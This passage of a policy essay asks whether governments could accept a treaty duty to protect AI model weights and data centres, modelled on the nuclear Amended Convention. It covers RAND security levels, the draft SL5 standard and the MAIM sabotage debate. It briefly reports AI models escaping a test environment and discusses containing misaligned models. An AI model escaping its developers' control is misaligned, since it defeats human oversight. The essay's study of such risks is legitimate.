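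The nuclear security summits helped move the process forward. Tobey (2016), in *Descending From the Summit*, quotes President Obama's 2009 call for new standards, more cooperation with Russia and a global summit, as part of a plan to secure vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Luongo (2010) called the first meeting unprecedented. At Seoul, leaders aimed to bring the Amendment into force by 2014, but it did not enter into force until 2016.

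The timing of the last acceptances suggests that the summits still mattered, since leaders like to have something to announce at such meetings. Twelve states accepted the Amendment in early 2016 before it reached its target on 8 April. Six of them did so between 30 March and 1 April, during or just before the final summit, and Pakistan had done so a week earlier.

The summits also partly got around the refusal of outside review. In 2014, 35 governments pledged to meet the aims of the IAEA's recommendations and to host periodic peer reviews, and China and India joined them later. The pledge was political and voluntary, and Russia, which stayed away from the 2016 summit, did not make it. The treaties remained weak on the points that France had listed. UNIDIR's *Global Nuclear Security* (2023) finds that they require neither minimum protection standards nor reports on how states implement their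 security measures.

### How rivals helped guard each other's sites

While diplomats argued over the treaty, American specialists were installing fences, sensors and accounting systems in Russia. The work began in the early 1990s, when US officials feared that unpaid guards and scientists would sell nuclear material. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2007 that the US Department of Energy had spent about $1.3 billion by 2006 on securing nuclear material in Russia and other countries. The department said it had secured 175 buildings in the former Soviet Union, which held about 300 tonnes of weapon-usable material. The GAO objected that this count included buildings that had received only quick, limited improvements, such as bricked-up windows or stronger doors, and still needed more work.

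Access was a constant problem because the Americans wanted to see what they were paying for, while the Russian authorities treated the layout and contents of many buildings as state secrets. In 2001, the GAO found that American teams had no access to 104 of the 252 buildings that needed better security. The programme survived several disputes between the two governments but not the one over Ukraine. The Boston Globe reported in January 2015 that Russian officials had told the Americans the previous month that they would no longer accept most of this help.

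Cooperation with China grew out of ordinary science. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes how Chinese physicists toured American laboratories in the 1970s, where their hosts took care to keep them away from classified work. In return, Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He walked through the tunnels, picked up rock samples with his hosts' permission and brought them home for Los Alamos to analyse. The visit was friendly, but it also gathered intelligence, because the samples helped American scientists interpret the seismic signals from Chinese tests.

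Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, concludes that collaboration with the United States improved China's nuclear security practices. He was close to this work and may judge it too favourably, but he is right that suspicion of espionage harmed cooperation. The two countries' weapons laboratories had worked together directly, including on a demonstration of systems for protecting nuclear material, but this ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American weapon designs. Hecker thinks that Americans exaggerate how much China's weapons programme owed to theft.

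The two governments later found a safer setting for the work, a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing, which opened in 2016. Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress, in *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, described successful cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic, despite disputes over trade and the South China Sea. Official engagement has since broken down. According to NTI (2026), experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026 to keep at least an unofficial conversation going.

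Pakistan accepted help on narrower terms. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million over six years helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, providing training and equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. Pakistan would not show the Americans where much of the equipment went. It was also wary of American locks for its warheads because it suspected that the locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons.

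In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether such help succeeds depends on how complex the technology is. A state can share a simple idea without revealing much, as American officials did in the early 1960s when they told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. More complex systems depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that specialists pass on by working side by side. Working together this way exposes secrets on both sides, and Ding finds that the transfer succeeds when the two countries' scientists already have strong working relationships. Without them, fear of exposure can block help that would benefit both governments.

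His explanation fits the contrast between Russia, where Russian and American weapons scientists were visiting each other's laboratories by 1992, and Pakistan, where there was no comparable relationship. China is harder to explain this way, because its scientists had known their American counterparts for two decades when an espionage scandal in Washington ended the work.

### Does anybody read protection as a threat?

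States were often suspicious, but mostly about things other than guards and fences. Russia refused to open its buildings partly because, as a former superpower, it resented having foreign auditors check its locks and wanted to be treated as a partner, not a recipient of aid. France likewise objected to peer review, although it was a close ally of the United States and had no reason to expect an attack from its reviewers.

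Pakistan worried more specifically that if American helpers learned where it kept its weapons, the United States might one day use that knowledge to seize or destroy them. An American offer to improve the guards could therefore make Pakistan feel less safe, even though it wanted better guards.

Fear of the protection itself is much harder to find in this history. The disputes in 2005 concerned sovereignty, secrecy and foreign armies, and the governments most worried about attacks wanted more legal protection for peaceful sites. Washington even paid to guard the nuclear material of a country that had missiles aimed at the United States. This is good evidence that a rival can regard ordinary physical protection as harmless.

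States' acceptance of nuclear protection is weaker evidence about protection in general. The negotiators dealt only with peaceful sites, so they never had to say whether a rival's buried command post was acceptable. The superpowers were far more wary of protection that affected the military balance. In 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because a side that could shield itself might be tempted to strike first. Iran's buried enrichment plant alarmed other governments partly because it would be hard to bomb. Almost no one sees fences, vetting and guards at declared civilian sites as a threat, but governments sometimes see hardening as one.

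States still have not fully accepted protection as a duty, even for ordinary guarding. *Nuclear Security: Rededication and Refocus*, a speech given after the summits and more than seventy years into the nuclear age, still set the goal of making good nuclear security "nothing special", an ordinary habit of every state.

### The conditions behind acceptance

The most important condition was a threat that governments could name without accusing one another. A terrorist with stolen plutonium might attack any country, so each state had a stake in its neighbours' security, as it did with drifting radiation. The United States could help Russia guard its plutonium because it did not need to be able to break into Russian stores. It relied on its own nuclear weapons for security against Russia, and better fences around plutonium in Siberia did not make those weapons less effective.

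Governments also gave up very little. They kept control of their guards, secrets and military sites, and many had to change little to comply. They probably would not have accepted the duty with compulsory inspections attached, since the experts discarded even regular reporting before the drafting began. Those concessions brought in many members, but the treaty does little to help outsiders judge whether a particular site is well guarded or what it is for.

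Pressure also mattered, but it worked slowly. Exporters could demand protection in the 1970s because buyers needed their uranium, but that leverage did not create a general duty to protect nuclear material at home. The thefts of the 1990s led to negotiations, and the attacks of 2001 persuaded the doubters, but it still took four summits to secure the last acceptances. Nuclear material had been dangerous and worth stealing throughout, but governments acted when thefts and attacks made the danger hard to ignore and the proposed duty exempted their most sensitive sites.

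## The case for a similar duty at AI sites

Governments accepted the nuclear duty largely because a terrorist could use one country's plutonium against any other. The case for a similar duty at AI sites rests on the same kind of danger. A criminal gang that stole the weights of a highly capable model could use them against hospitals in Shanghai as easily as in Chicago, so China and the United States each stand to gain from better security at the other's sites. A published standard would also help rivals judge why a site has guards, vetting and access controls, because they could look up the rule that called for them.

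Most treaty proposals for AI have had aims other than a duty to protect AI sites. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites plans for coordinated pauses, a framework convention on global AI challenges and a multinational consortium. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes a treaty to halt development. The case for a protection duty therefore has to draw on proposals for security standards, such as those by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and Lisa Thiergart and colleagues at the Security Level 5 Task Force. Much of this work addresses American or Western governments and treats China as a likely thief, so these researchers might not welcome a standard they had to share with China.

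### Why a rival might want better locks

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the technical side of the argument. Google reportedly spent nearly $200 million training Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights of such a model needs only its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND priced that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens. Both figures are out of date, but the gap between them explains why a terrorist group that could never train a leading model could afford to use a stolen one.

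RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its day, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Unlike nuclear weapons, models are easy to copy and spread, and the defence analyst Paul Scharre warns in CyberScoop that a single person can leak one. This is a fair objection to any scheme that depends on keeping models secure forever. But if one leak is enough, every government also has a reason to care about the worst-guarded site in the world.

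Companies will probably spend too little on security if governments leave it to them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* explains that a private firm doesn't bear all the harm from a breach, since part of it falls on national security and on the firm's competitors. The same reasoning applies between countries, since a government that neglects security at its AI sites doesn't bear the harm that a stolen model does abroad.

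Strict security also slows research. A developer that isolates its models may fall behind a foreign competitor that leaves its own connected, so both have a reason to prefer a rule that binds the other too. Nuclear security had no such problem, and rivals accepted the 2005 Amendment without waiting for one another.

Whether a rival would welcome stronger security at an AI developer depends on how it weighs thefts by others against its own. Suppose an American developer has weak security, and each year there is a 20% chance that criminals, terrorists or a third country will steal its model weights and a 50% chance that China will. Strong security would cut those chances to 2% and 10%. If a theft by others would do China 100 units of harm, the stronger security would save China an average of 18 units a year. If stealing the weights itself would be worth 30 units to China, it would also lose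 an average of 12 units a year, leaving it 6 units better off overall. If a theft by others would do China only 50 units of harm, it would be 3 units worse off.

The figures are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. As models become more dangerous in criminals' hands, thefts do more harm, which strengthens the case for a duty. Better models are also more valuable to thieves, and nobody knows whether that value or the harm from theft will grow faster.

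### RAND's attackers and levels

A duty to protect needs a standard that specifies what protection is required. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, then set a security level for each class based on what a site would need to stop it. The table combines these levels with the definitions that *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

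| Level | Attackers to stop | Rough size of one operation | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, basic access control |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guarded data centres, visitor logs, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme |
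| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, no personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Insiders have far less money than a crime syndicate, but they are in the third class because they start with access. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

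This scale has a clear advantage over a nuclear design basis threat, which governments usually keep secret, because RAND has published the types of attacker each level is meant to stop. A government could announce that a site must meet SL3 without disclosing what its intelligence services know about any particular gang, and a rival would know roughly what security to expect there.

RAND did not write the levels as law, however, and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level is meant for, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to". The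 levels also cover only theft, whereas the nuclear rules require states to consider theft and sabotage separately.

Criminals, terrorists and insiders all fall within the scale's third class of attacker, so a site at SL3 already stops most of the thieves whom every government fears. SL4 and SL5 mainly add protection against states, so the shared interest may not extend to those levels. China, for example, might want American developers to reach SL3 but not SL5.

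The best reply is that a rival state also has reason to worry about theft by other states and by criminals. China may not want North Korea to have a leading American model, and security that keeps out one intelligence service tends to keep out others. A government that steals a model also creates another copy that criminals could steal, perhaps from a less secure building. These considerations extend the shared interest in security above SL3, though that interest weakens as security becomes good enough to stop the rival itself.

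### The draft SL5 Standard

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed text on the top level. They wrote it for the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that draws on about 100 specialists from AI companies, data-centre firms and government. According to Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, the Task Force wants to keep unsafe models away from malicious states and other groups. This aim is close to the argument from shared harm. Version 0.1 of the standard covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip design.

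Under the draft, the network where a developer builds and uses its most sensitive models has no connection to outside networks. It can span several sites joined by encrypted links. Every link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

This network contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks that hold the models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Each enclave must stay within one facility. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed can run there. AI models run research experiments outside the enclave, on confined machines.

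A hardware limit on the enclave's outgoing traffic slows the theft of model weights even if every other defence fails. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is 10 kilobytes a second. A thief who used the whole connection undetected would need just over three years to copy them. The same connection carries about 10,000 characters of plain text a second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a product with millions of users. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that staff need. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits in 2024, with some calling them extremely useful and others thinking them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

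The rooms follow parts of ICD 705, the American rules for places where intelligence staff handle their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, with no windows unless a safety code requires them, and shielding stops radio signals from leaking out. People enter through interlocking doors that stop anyone slipping in behind them. Responders must reach an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material lies in the open, or 15 if it is in approved containers. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The paper expresses doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough on their own, and raises the question of whether governments should help.

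The draft lists attacks ranging from bribed insiders and physical intruders to tampered hardware, but not missiles, and its main measures include neither burial nor air defence. A developer that met the draft and also put its servers under a mountain would be going beyond it. A worried rival needs this distinction between the draft's measures and further protection, which the nuclear rules do not make. But RAND's longer list of attacks includes a military takeover, so a treaty would have to state where legitimate protection ends.

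The draft is less helpful in naming, as a primary use case, a laboratory close to automating AI research entirely, whose models are valuable more for internal research than for serving customers. That is close to the kind of project a rival would fear most. The Task Force also wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and a rival who saw a laboratory seal itself off that quickly would have reason for alarm. Governments could reduce that alarm by publishing the threshold for SL5 years in advance, so that the switch followed a known rule, though the rival would still learn that a model had crossed the threshold.

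SL5 is also not yet common practice, so a new duty would not simply confirm what developers already do. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that the best current practice at leading developers falls short of it. The team is now building mock SL5 data centres with some of these developers, according to MATS's *Guy*. Until ordinary developers adopt SL5 measures, an isolated site will still look suspicious.

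### Official standards

Governments have begun to write standards, but the results so far are voluntary and incomplete. The US government's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. In response, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), as the draft is titled, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and looks for threats that existing advice overlooks. The draft was open for comment until 25 September.

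The threats they identify include insiders, altered hardware, distillation and the interception of traffic between data centres that train one model together. Their remedies are mostly familiar, such as giving each user and program as little access as possible and having a person approve critical steps. They cover only the computing environment and leave to a related initiative the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff, which are the parts that most resemble nuclear physical protection. NIST and the US Department of War have put facility construction and physical and personnel security on the programme of a joint workshop. In November 2026, Rajic (2026), in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, was still urging policymakers to consider protecting the physical infrastructure of data centres.

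Older standards fill only part of the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that the most widely used ones do not suit AI training. For example, they deal poorly with checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that a developer saves during training so that training can resume after a fault. The report recommends adding AI-specific requirements to proven standards rather than writing new ones, and NIST (2025) is developing such additions for AI systems in general.

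Voluntary advice can become compulsory without a treaty. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), points out that the US government has written earlier NIST publications into its contracts, and expects that it may do the same with this one. The IAEA's recommendations gained force in a similar way when uranium suppliers made them a condition of sale. IAPS suggests that governments could use an AI data-centre standard to set export requirements for chips. A country that wanted advanced American chips would then have to guard them, and the models that ran on them, to the agreed level. This pressure would work on countries the United States is willing to supply, but it would do little to bring in China, whose access to the best chips Washington restricts.

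### The duty at three kinds of site

The example below uses invented categories to show what a treaty might require. As under the nuclear treaty, each government would write and enforce the detailed rules.

Article 2A(1) of the Amended Convention has four aims. The first, preventing theft, carries over almost word for word, with model weights in place of plutonium. Instead of locating and recovering missing material, a government would have to find out quickly what the thief copied, cancel any stolen passwords and keys, and ask hosting companies to remove copies that appeared online. Preventing sabotage would cover tampering that could endanger the public, such as planting a hidden instruction in a model that helps to run a power grid. The fourth aim in an AI treaty would be to limit what people could do with a stolen or altered model, rather than the effects of radiation. For instance, if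 the model was good at finding software flaws, the developer could use its own copy to find the same flaws and warn the companies that had to repair them.

Several other articles need only small changes. A counterpart to Article 5 would have a government that lost a dangerous model warn others and tell them enough about the model's abilities to let them prepare. A counterpart to Article 7 would make it a crime to steal weights or tamper with them dangerously, and would require members to prosecute or extradite suspects. Under a counterpart to Article 14, governments would publish their protection rules but could keep guard rosters and network plans secret.

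The graded approach needs categories, as the nuclear treaty has for plutonium and uranium. Governments could sort sites by the worst that a thief could do with the models inside. A Class 1 site would hold an unpublished model that could help a small group cause mass deaths, and only the developer's staff would use it. A Class 2 site would hold an unpublished but less dangerous model that serves customers over the internet. A Class 3 site would hold only models whose weights anyone can download, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of those.

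| Site | The duty requires | The duty permits | The duty gives no reason for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | SL5: isolated network, weight enclaves, limits on outgoing traffic, two-person rule | Extra guards, backup power | Burial, air defence, hiding the site's existence |
| Class 2 | SL3: guarded building, copy-resistant access to weights, checks on insiders | Stricter vetting, limits on outgoing traffic | Cutting every outside link, burial, air defence |
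| Class 3 | SL1: ordinary access control and up-to-date software | Guards against chip theft | Weight enclaves, radio shielding, burial, air defence |

A government could still adopt the measures in the last column, but it could not cite the duty as its reason. For example, radio shielding would be routine at a Class 1 site, but if a government declared a Class 3 site and then lined the rooms with shielding, its rivals could ask why the site needed it.

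A site can't cut its outside links if the developer wants to sell online access to a Class 1 model. RAND exempted models in commercial use from isolation and called for more research on special hardware that could protect them. A treaty that followed the nuclear wording would let a government argue that full isolation was not "reasonable and practicable" at such sites. That would spare the industry the burden of isolating them, but it would leave some of the most dangerous models at the sites with the most outside connections.

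Classification is harder still, because governments have no agreed measure of a model's danger comparable to weight for plutonium. The draft SL5 Standard lets each organisation choose the threshold at which a model needs the highest protection. Governments could agree on common tests of what a model can do, but an outsider would need access to the model to run them. Without such access, a government could declare its site Class 1 as an excuse for secrecy.

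The illustration also leaves out research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues devised a separate set of levels for them, because secrets exist in conversations, documents and people's memories as well as on servers. A developer might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its secrets at the second. The argument from shared harm is also weaker for secrets, because a training method is most useful to someone with the chips to apply it, who is more likely to be a competing company or state than a terrorist group. And the measures for the highest levels include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which would look much like a secret weapons programme to a foreign observer. A treaty might do best to cover weights and leave secrets to each country.

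### Copies that nobody can return

Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of stolen weights, so security depends almost entirely on preventing theft, and prevention has to work at every site.

Suppose ten sites around the world hold comparably dangerous models, and each has a 3% chance of having its model weights stolen in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Reducing the annual risk to 0.5% at all ten sites lowers the five-year chance to about 22%. If nine sites reach 0.5% but the tenth has a 10% annual risk, the five-year chance is about 53%. Most of the danger then comes from one careless owner, so the other nine have a strong interest in a rule that binds it.

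The theft of weights may also be easier to prevent than the theft of most digital secrets. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and moving that much data unnoticed is difficult. The limit on an enclave's outgoing traffic takes advantage of their size.

Publication is the larger problem, because a duty to guard a dangerous model achieves little if another member lets everyone download an equally dangerous one. The treaty would need to come with some understanding about which models developers may publish. This would require more of governments than the nuclear negotiators did, since some companies publish weights as a business strategy, while no state wanted to give plutonium away.

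### Sabotage that a rival might welcome

The shared interest is weakest for sabotage, since a rival may be delighted by a competitor's failed training run.

One reply is to limit the duty to preventing theft. The SL5 draft already partly allows for this, because a developer that worries only about the theft of weights and cryptographic keys can apply a different selection of its construction rules from one that also fears sabotage. In practice, though, guards and the two-person rule stop saboteurs as readily as thieves, so a rival that accepted a duty against theft would also lose many of its opportunities for sabotage.

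A better reply is that a rival has a selfish reason to want an AI site secure, even when it hopes the project inside will fail. An escaped model could do damage in any country, which makes it the closest thing in AI to radiation drifting over a border. OpenAI's models have already broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Thiergart and colleagues find that the defences against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, overlap substantially with the defences against hostile states, so many of the measures that protect a site from attack would also help contain its models.

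How much that reason matters to a rival government depends on whether it is more afraid of a dangerous accident or of a successful breakout by its competitor. It may accept strong security at the competitor's laboratory if it mainly expects an accident, but it will want to keep its ability to get in if it mainly expects a breakout.

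## The case that heavy protection is itself a threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang argue that rival states are safe as long as each can disable the other's bid for dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If they are right, an AI site that no rival can sabotage is dangerous even when its owner has no hostile plans.

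### How sabotage could keep the peace

The theory starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole control of such a system could develop new weapons so quickly that even a nuclear arsenal might not deter it. In their example, an American promise to use the system peacefully would not reassure Russia. A failed project might be no better for Russia, since an AI that escaped its developers' control could threaten every country. So a rival has a reason to intervene whether it expects the project to succeed or fail.

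Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. They say that in most projections such a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

A rival would escalate in steps, starting with espionage and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, and eventually to missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Each step gives the other government a chance to back down before the next. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, adds grimmer possibilities, including the assassination of AI researchers and a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would wreck electronics across much of the country.

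All of this depends on rivals being able to reach the sites, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they currently can. The largest data centres give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a determined state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only with time and money that it would rather spend on staying ahead.

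### The missile-defence comparison

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that fortifying AI sites would unsettle rivals, as a missile shield would have during the Cold War, and they call for formal understandings that states will not do it. The United States and the Soviet Union each relied on being able to destroy the other in retaliation. If one side had built a shield, the other would have had to build more missiles or consider firing first. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, each agreed to defend no more than two areas, with at most 100 interceptors at each, and so left most of its people exposed.

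Such an understanding would be harder to police than the ABM Treaty. Governments could use satellites to count the launchers and large radars of a missile-defence system, and would probably spot the excavation for an underground data centre, but satellite images would not show that a developer had started to vet its engineers properly. Governments can also change their minds about staying exposed, as the United States did when it left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

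The Cold War also offers a precedent for the opposite conclusion. Both superpowers hardened their missile silos and hid missiles in submarines, and many strategists welcomed this because a government that expects its missiles to survive an attack has less reason to fire them early. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr draws on this history to argue that the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas under MAIM both sides would permanently threaten one.

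Hardening a missile silo protected a state's ability to retaliate, which endangered only those who attacked first. Hardening an AI site may not be as harmless, depending on what the project inside might produce. If the project could produce a weapon that made retaliation impossible, hardening the site would take away a rival's last chance to prevent that weapon.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. Under MAIM, a state disables a threatening project before it succeeds, much as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, rather than waiting to retaliate. This answers the point about retaliation but makes MAIM less reassuring. The superpowers kept the peace with nuclear weapons they never fired at each other, while a policy of pre-emption leads to real attacks whenever warnings fail.

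### How much protection would be too much

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not object to all protection, since the nonproliferation part of their strategy aims to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They therefore need to distinguish protection against such thieves from protection that would make a site immune to action by other states.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not say precisely when protection becomes a threat. They advise states to avoid hardening their projects "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation", which leaves other states to judge what counts as drastic. They are more definite about a state that keeps pursuing superintelligence despite several rounds of sabotage, hardens its project and dismisses demands for transparency and negotiation. In their view, other states would then have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent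 intentions" and could justifiably consider "sober next steps".

The sabotage comes before the hardening, which weakens this inference, because a government with ordinary aims would also strengthen its sites after a foreign power had attacked them. In the earlier numerical example, seeing a buried cluster raised a rival's estimate of a planned breakout from 10% to about 53%, because few governments with ordinary aims would bury one. If a campaign of sabotage led 40% of those governments to bury their clusters, along with 60% of the governments planning a breakout, burial would raise the estimate only to about 14%. Most of the evidence of a planned breakout would then have to come from a government's refusal of transparency, but governments also refuse inspection for ordinary reasons of secrecy, as France did in the nuclear negotiations.

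Some supporters of MAIM worry about strong security as well as bunkers. One defender of the theory, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists developments that would erode mutual vulnerability, including projects so secure that rivals struggle to observe them or steal their weights. The comment also calls weight theft arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two sides, which implies that a Chinese spy who copies an American model may be helping to keep the peace.

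Delaney proposes a more definite limit, suggesting that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want developers to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale. Weaker security would let rivals see more of what a project was doing. It would also make cyberattacks more effective, reducing rivals' need to use missiles.

That second reason is important for a protection duty because good ordinary security can make a war more likely. A rival that wants to stop a project may never consider a strike if it can bribe an engineer or corrupt the training software. Once vetting and isolated networks prevent this, it must either accept the project or bomb it.

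The same reasoning might support a lower limit than Delaney's, because the lower rungs of the ladder are mostly state operations that SL4 is already meant to defeat and SL3 is not. An AI treaty that required SL5 at the most dangerous sites would exceed either limit, even if it did not support burying the sites or giving them air defences.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage can deter states from building superintelligence the way the threat of retaliation deterred nuclear attacks. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but developers approach superintelligence in small steps, and no single step may look serious enough to justify sabotage. A state may also conceal its project, rebuild what a rival destroys or move the training elsewhere. It can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in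 its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could instead threaten massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and make their progress hard to judge from outside. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination over red lines. They offer it partly as a way to deter attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja would treat similar behaviour as proof of hostility. Two American strategists could therefore recommend the same bunker for opposite reasons, and a Chinese official could not tell from the bunker which reason the government had acted on.

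Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken the grid down. A state also doesn't need to know who would sabotage its project, as long as it expects somebody to. These are good arguments that a vague threat can still deter, but they don't help if the sabotage would fail.

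*Refining MAIM* (2025) focuses on this weakness. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours halting the development of superintelligence. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they might well notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. The essay also reports that in tabletop exercises, teams playing the United States and China regularly used covert sabotage, which slowed both sides but stopped neither, though it acknowledges that the sample is small.

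MIRI also finds the original proposal circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like an inspection to find out whether a rival has done anything that justifies the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the suspected project, such as the rival's wider economy, but the rival would probably regard this as blackmail.

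Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a similar complaint in an earlier RAND essay, calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion and that sabotaging it is self-defence. Each description fits some cases. A state that disables a breakout already under way has a reasonable claim to self-defence, but one that attacks a commercial laboratory because it misread the evidence does not. From a distance, a state may be unable to tell which it is doing.

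The RAND essay also points out that a government gains little by giving in, because it would lose roughly as much by stopping its project as it would if a rival sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway, but argue that the threat would still slow them, partly because they would have to spend money on hardening. This is in tension with the rest of their case, because the spending slows the project only for a while and leaves behind a site that rivals can no longer reach.

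On escalation, Mazarr repeats the earlier essay's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since intelligence services will look for ways into foreign data centres with or without it. RAND's game-theory paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* supports them on this point. In its simplest version, a single contest between the United States and China, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two sides end up sabotaging each other. That makes sabotage likely but doesn't make it safe, and a declared policy of preventive attack could still make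 an anxious government quicker to act.

Other critics question whether AI could bring the dominance that would justify so much risk. James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that advanced AI will not enable either a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against its missiles. If he is right, a rival has no need to attack even a well-protected site. But Mueller observes in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a government that disagreed with Fearon might still attack.

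Delaney puts numbers on these doubts, with China as the potential saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will attack American projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Together, these estimates give about a 25% chance that all three will happen. They are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that a careful reader of the whole debate considers MAIM a serious possibility, though less likely than not.

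### How long strikes would delay a project

One quantitative model tests the upper part of the ladder. It sets a target for the "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) needed to train a superintelligent model. It uses forecasts of how fast American and Chinese computing power will grow, with China's share of the world total falling to 9% by the time of the strikes. In the model, software also improves faster when researchers have more chips to experiment on. The author then removed part of a country's computing power, as missiles might, and measured how much later the country reached the target.

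| Attack | Effect on the defender |
|---|---|
| One round of strikes on the largest data centres, destroying 50–90% of computing power | Very little delay |
| Strikes on the factories that make and package advanced chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but mainly if the strikes come early |
| Both together | Not much more peak delay, but the strikes stay effective until later in development |
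| Both, then the destruction of 90% of new computing power every month | A much longer delay |

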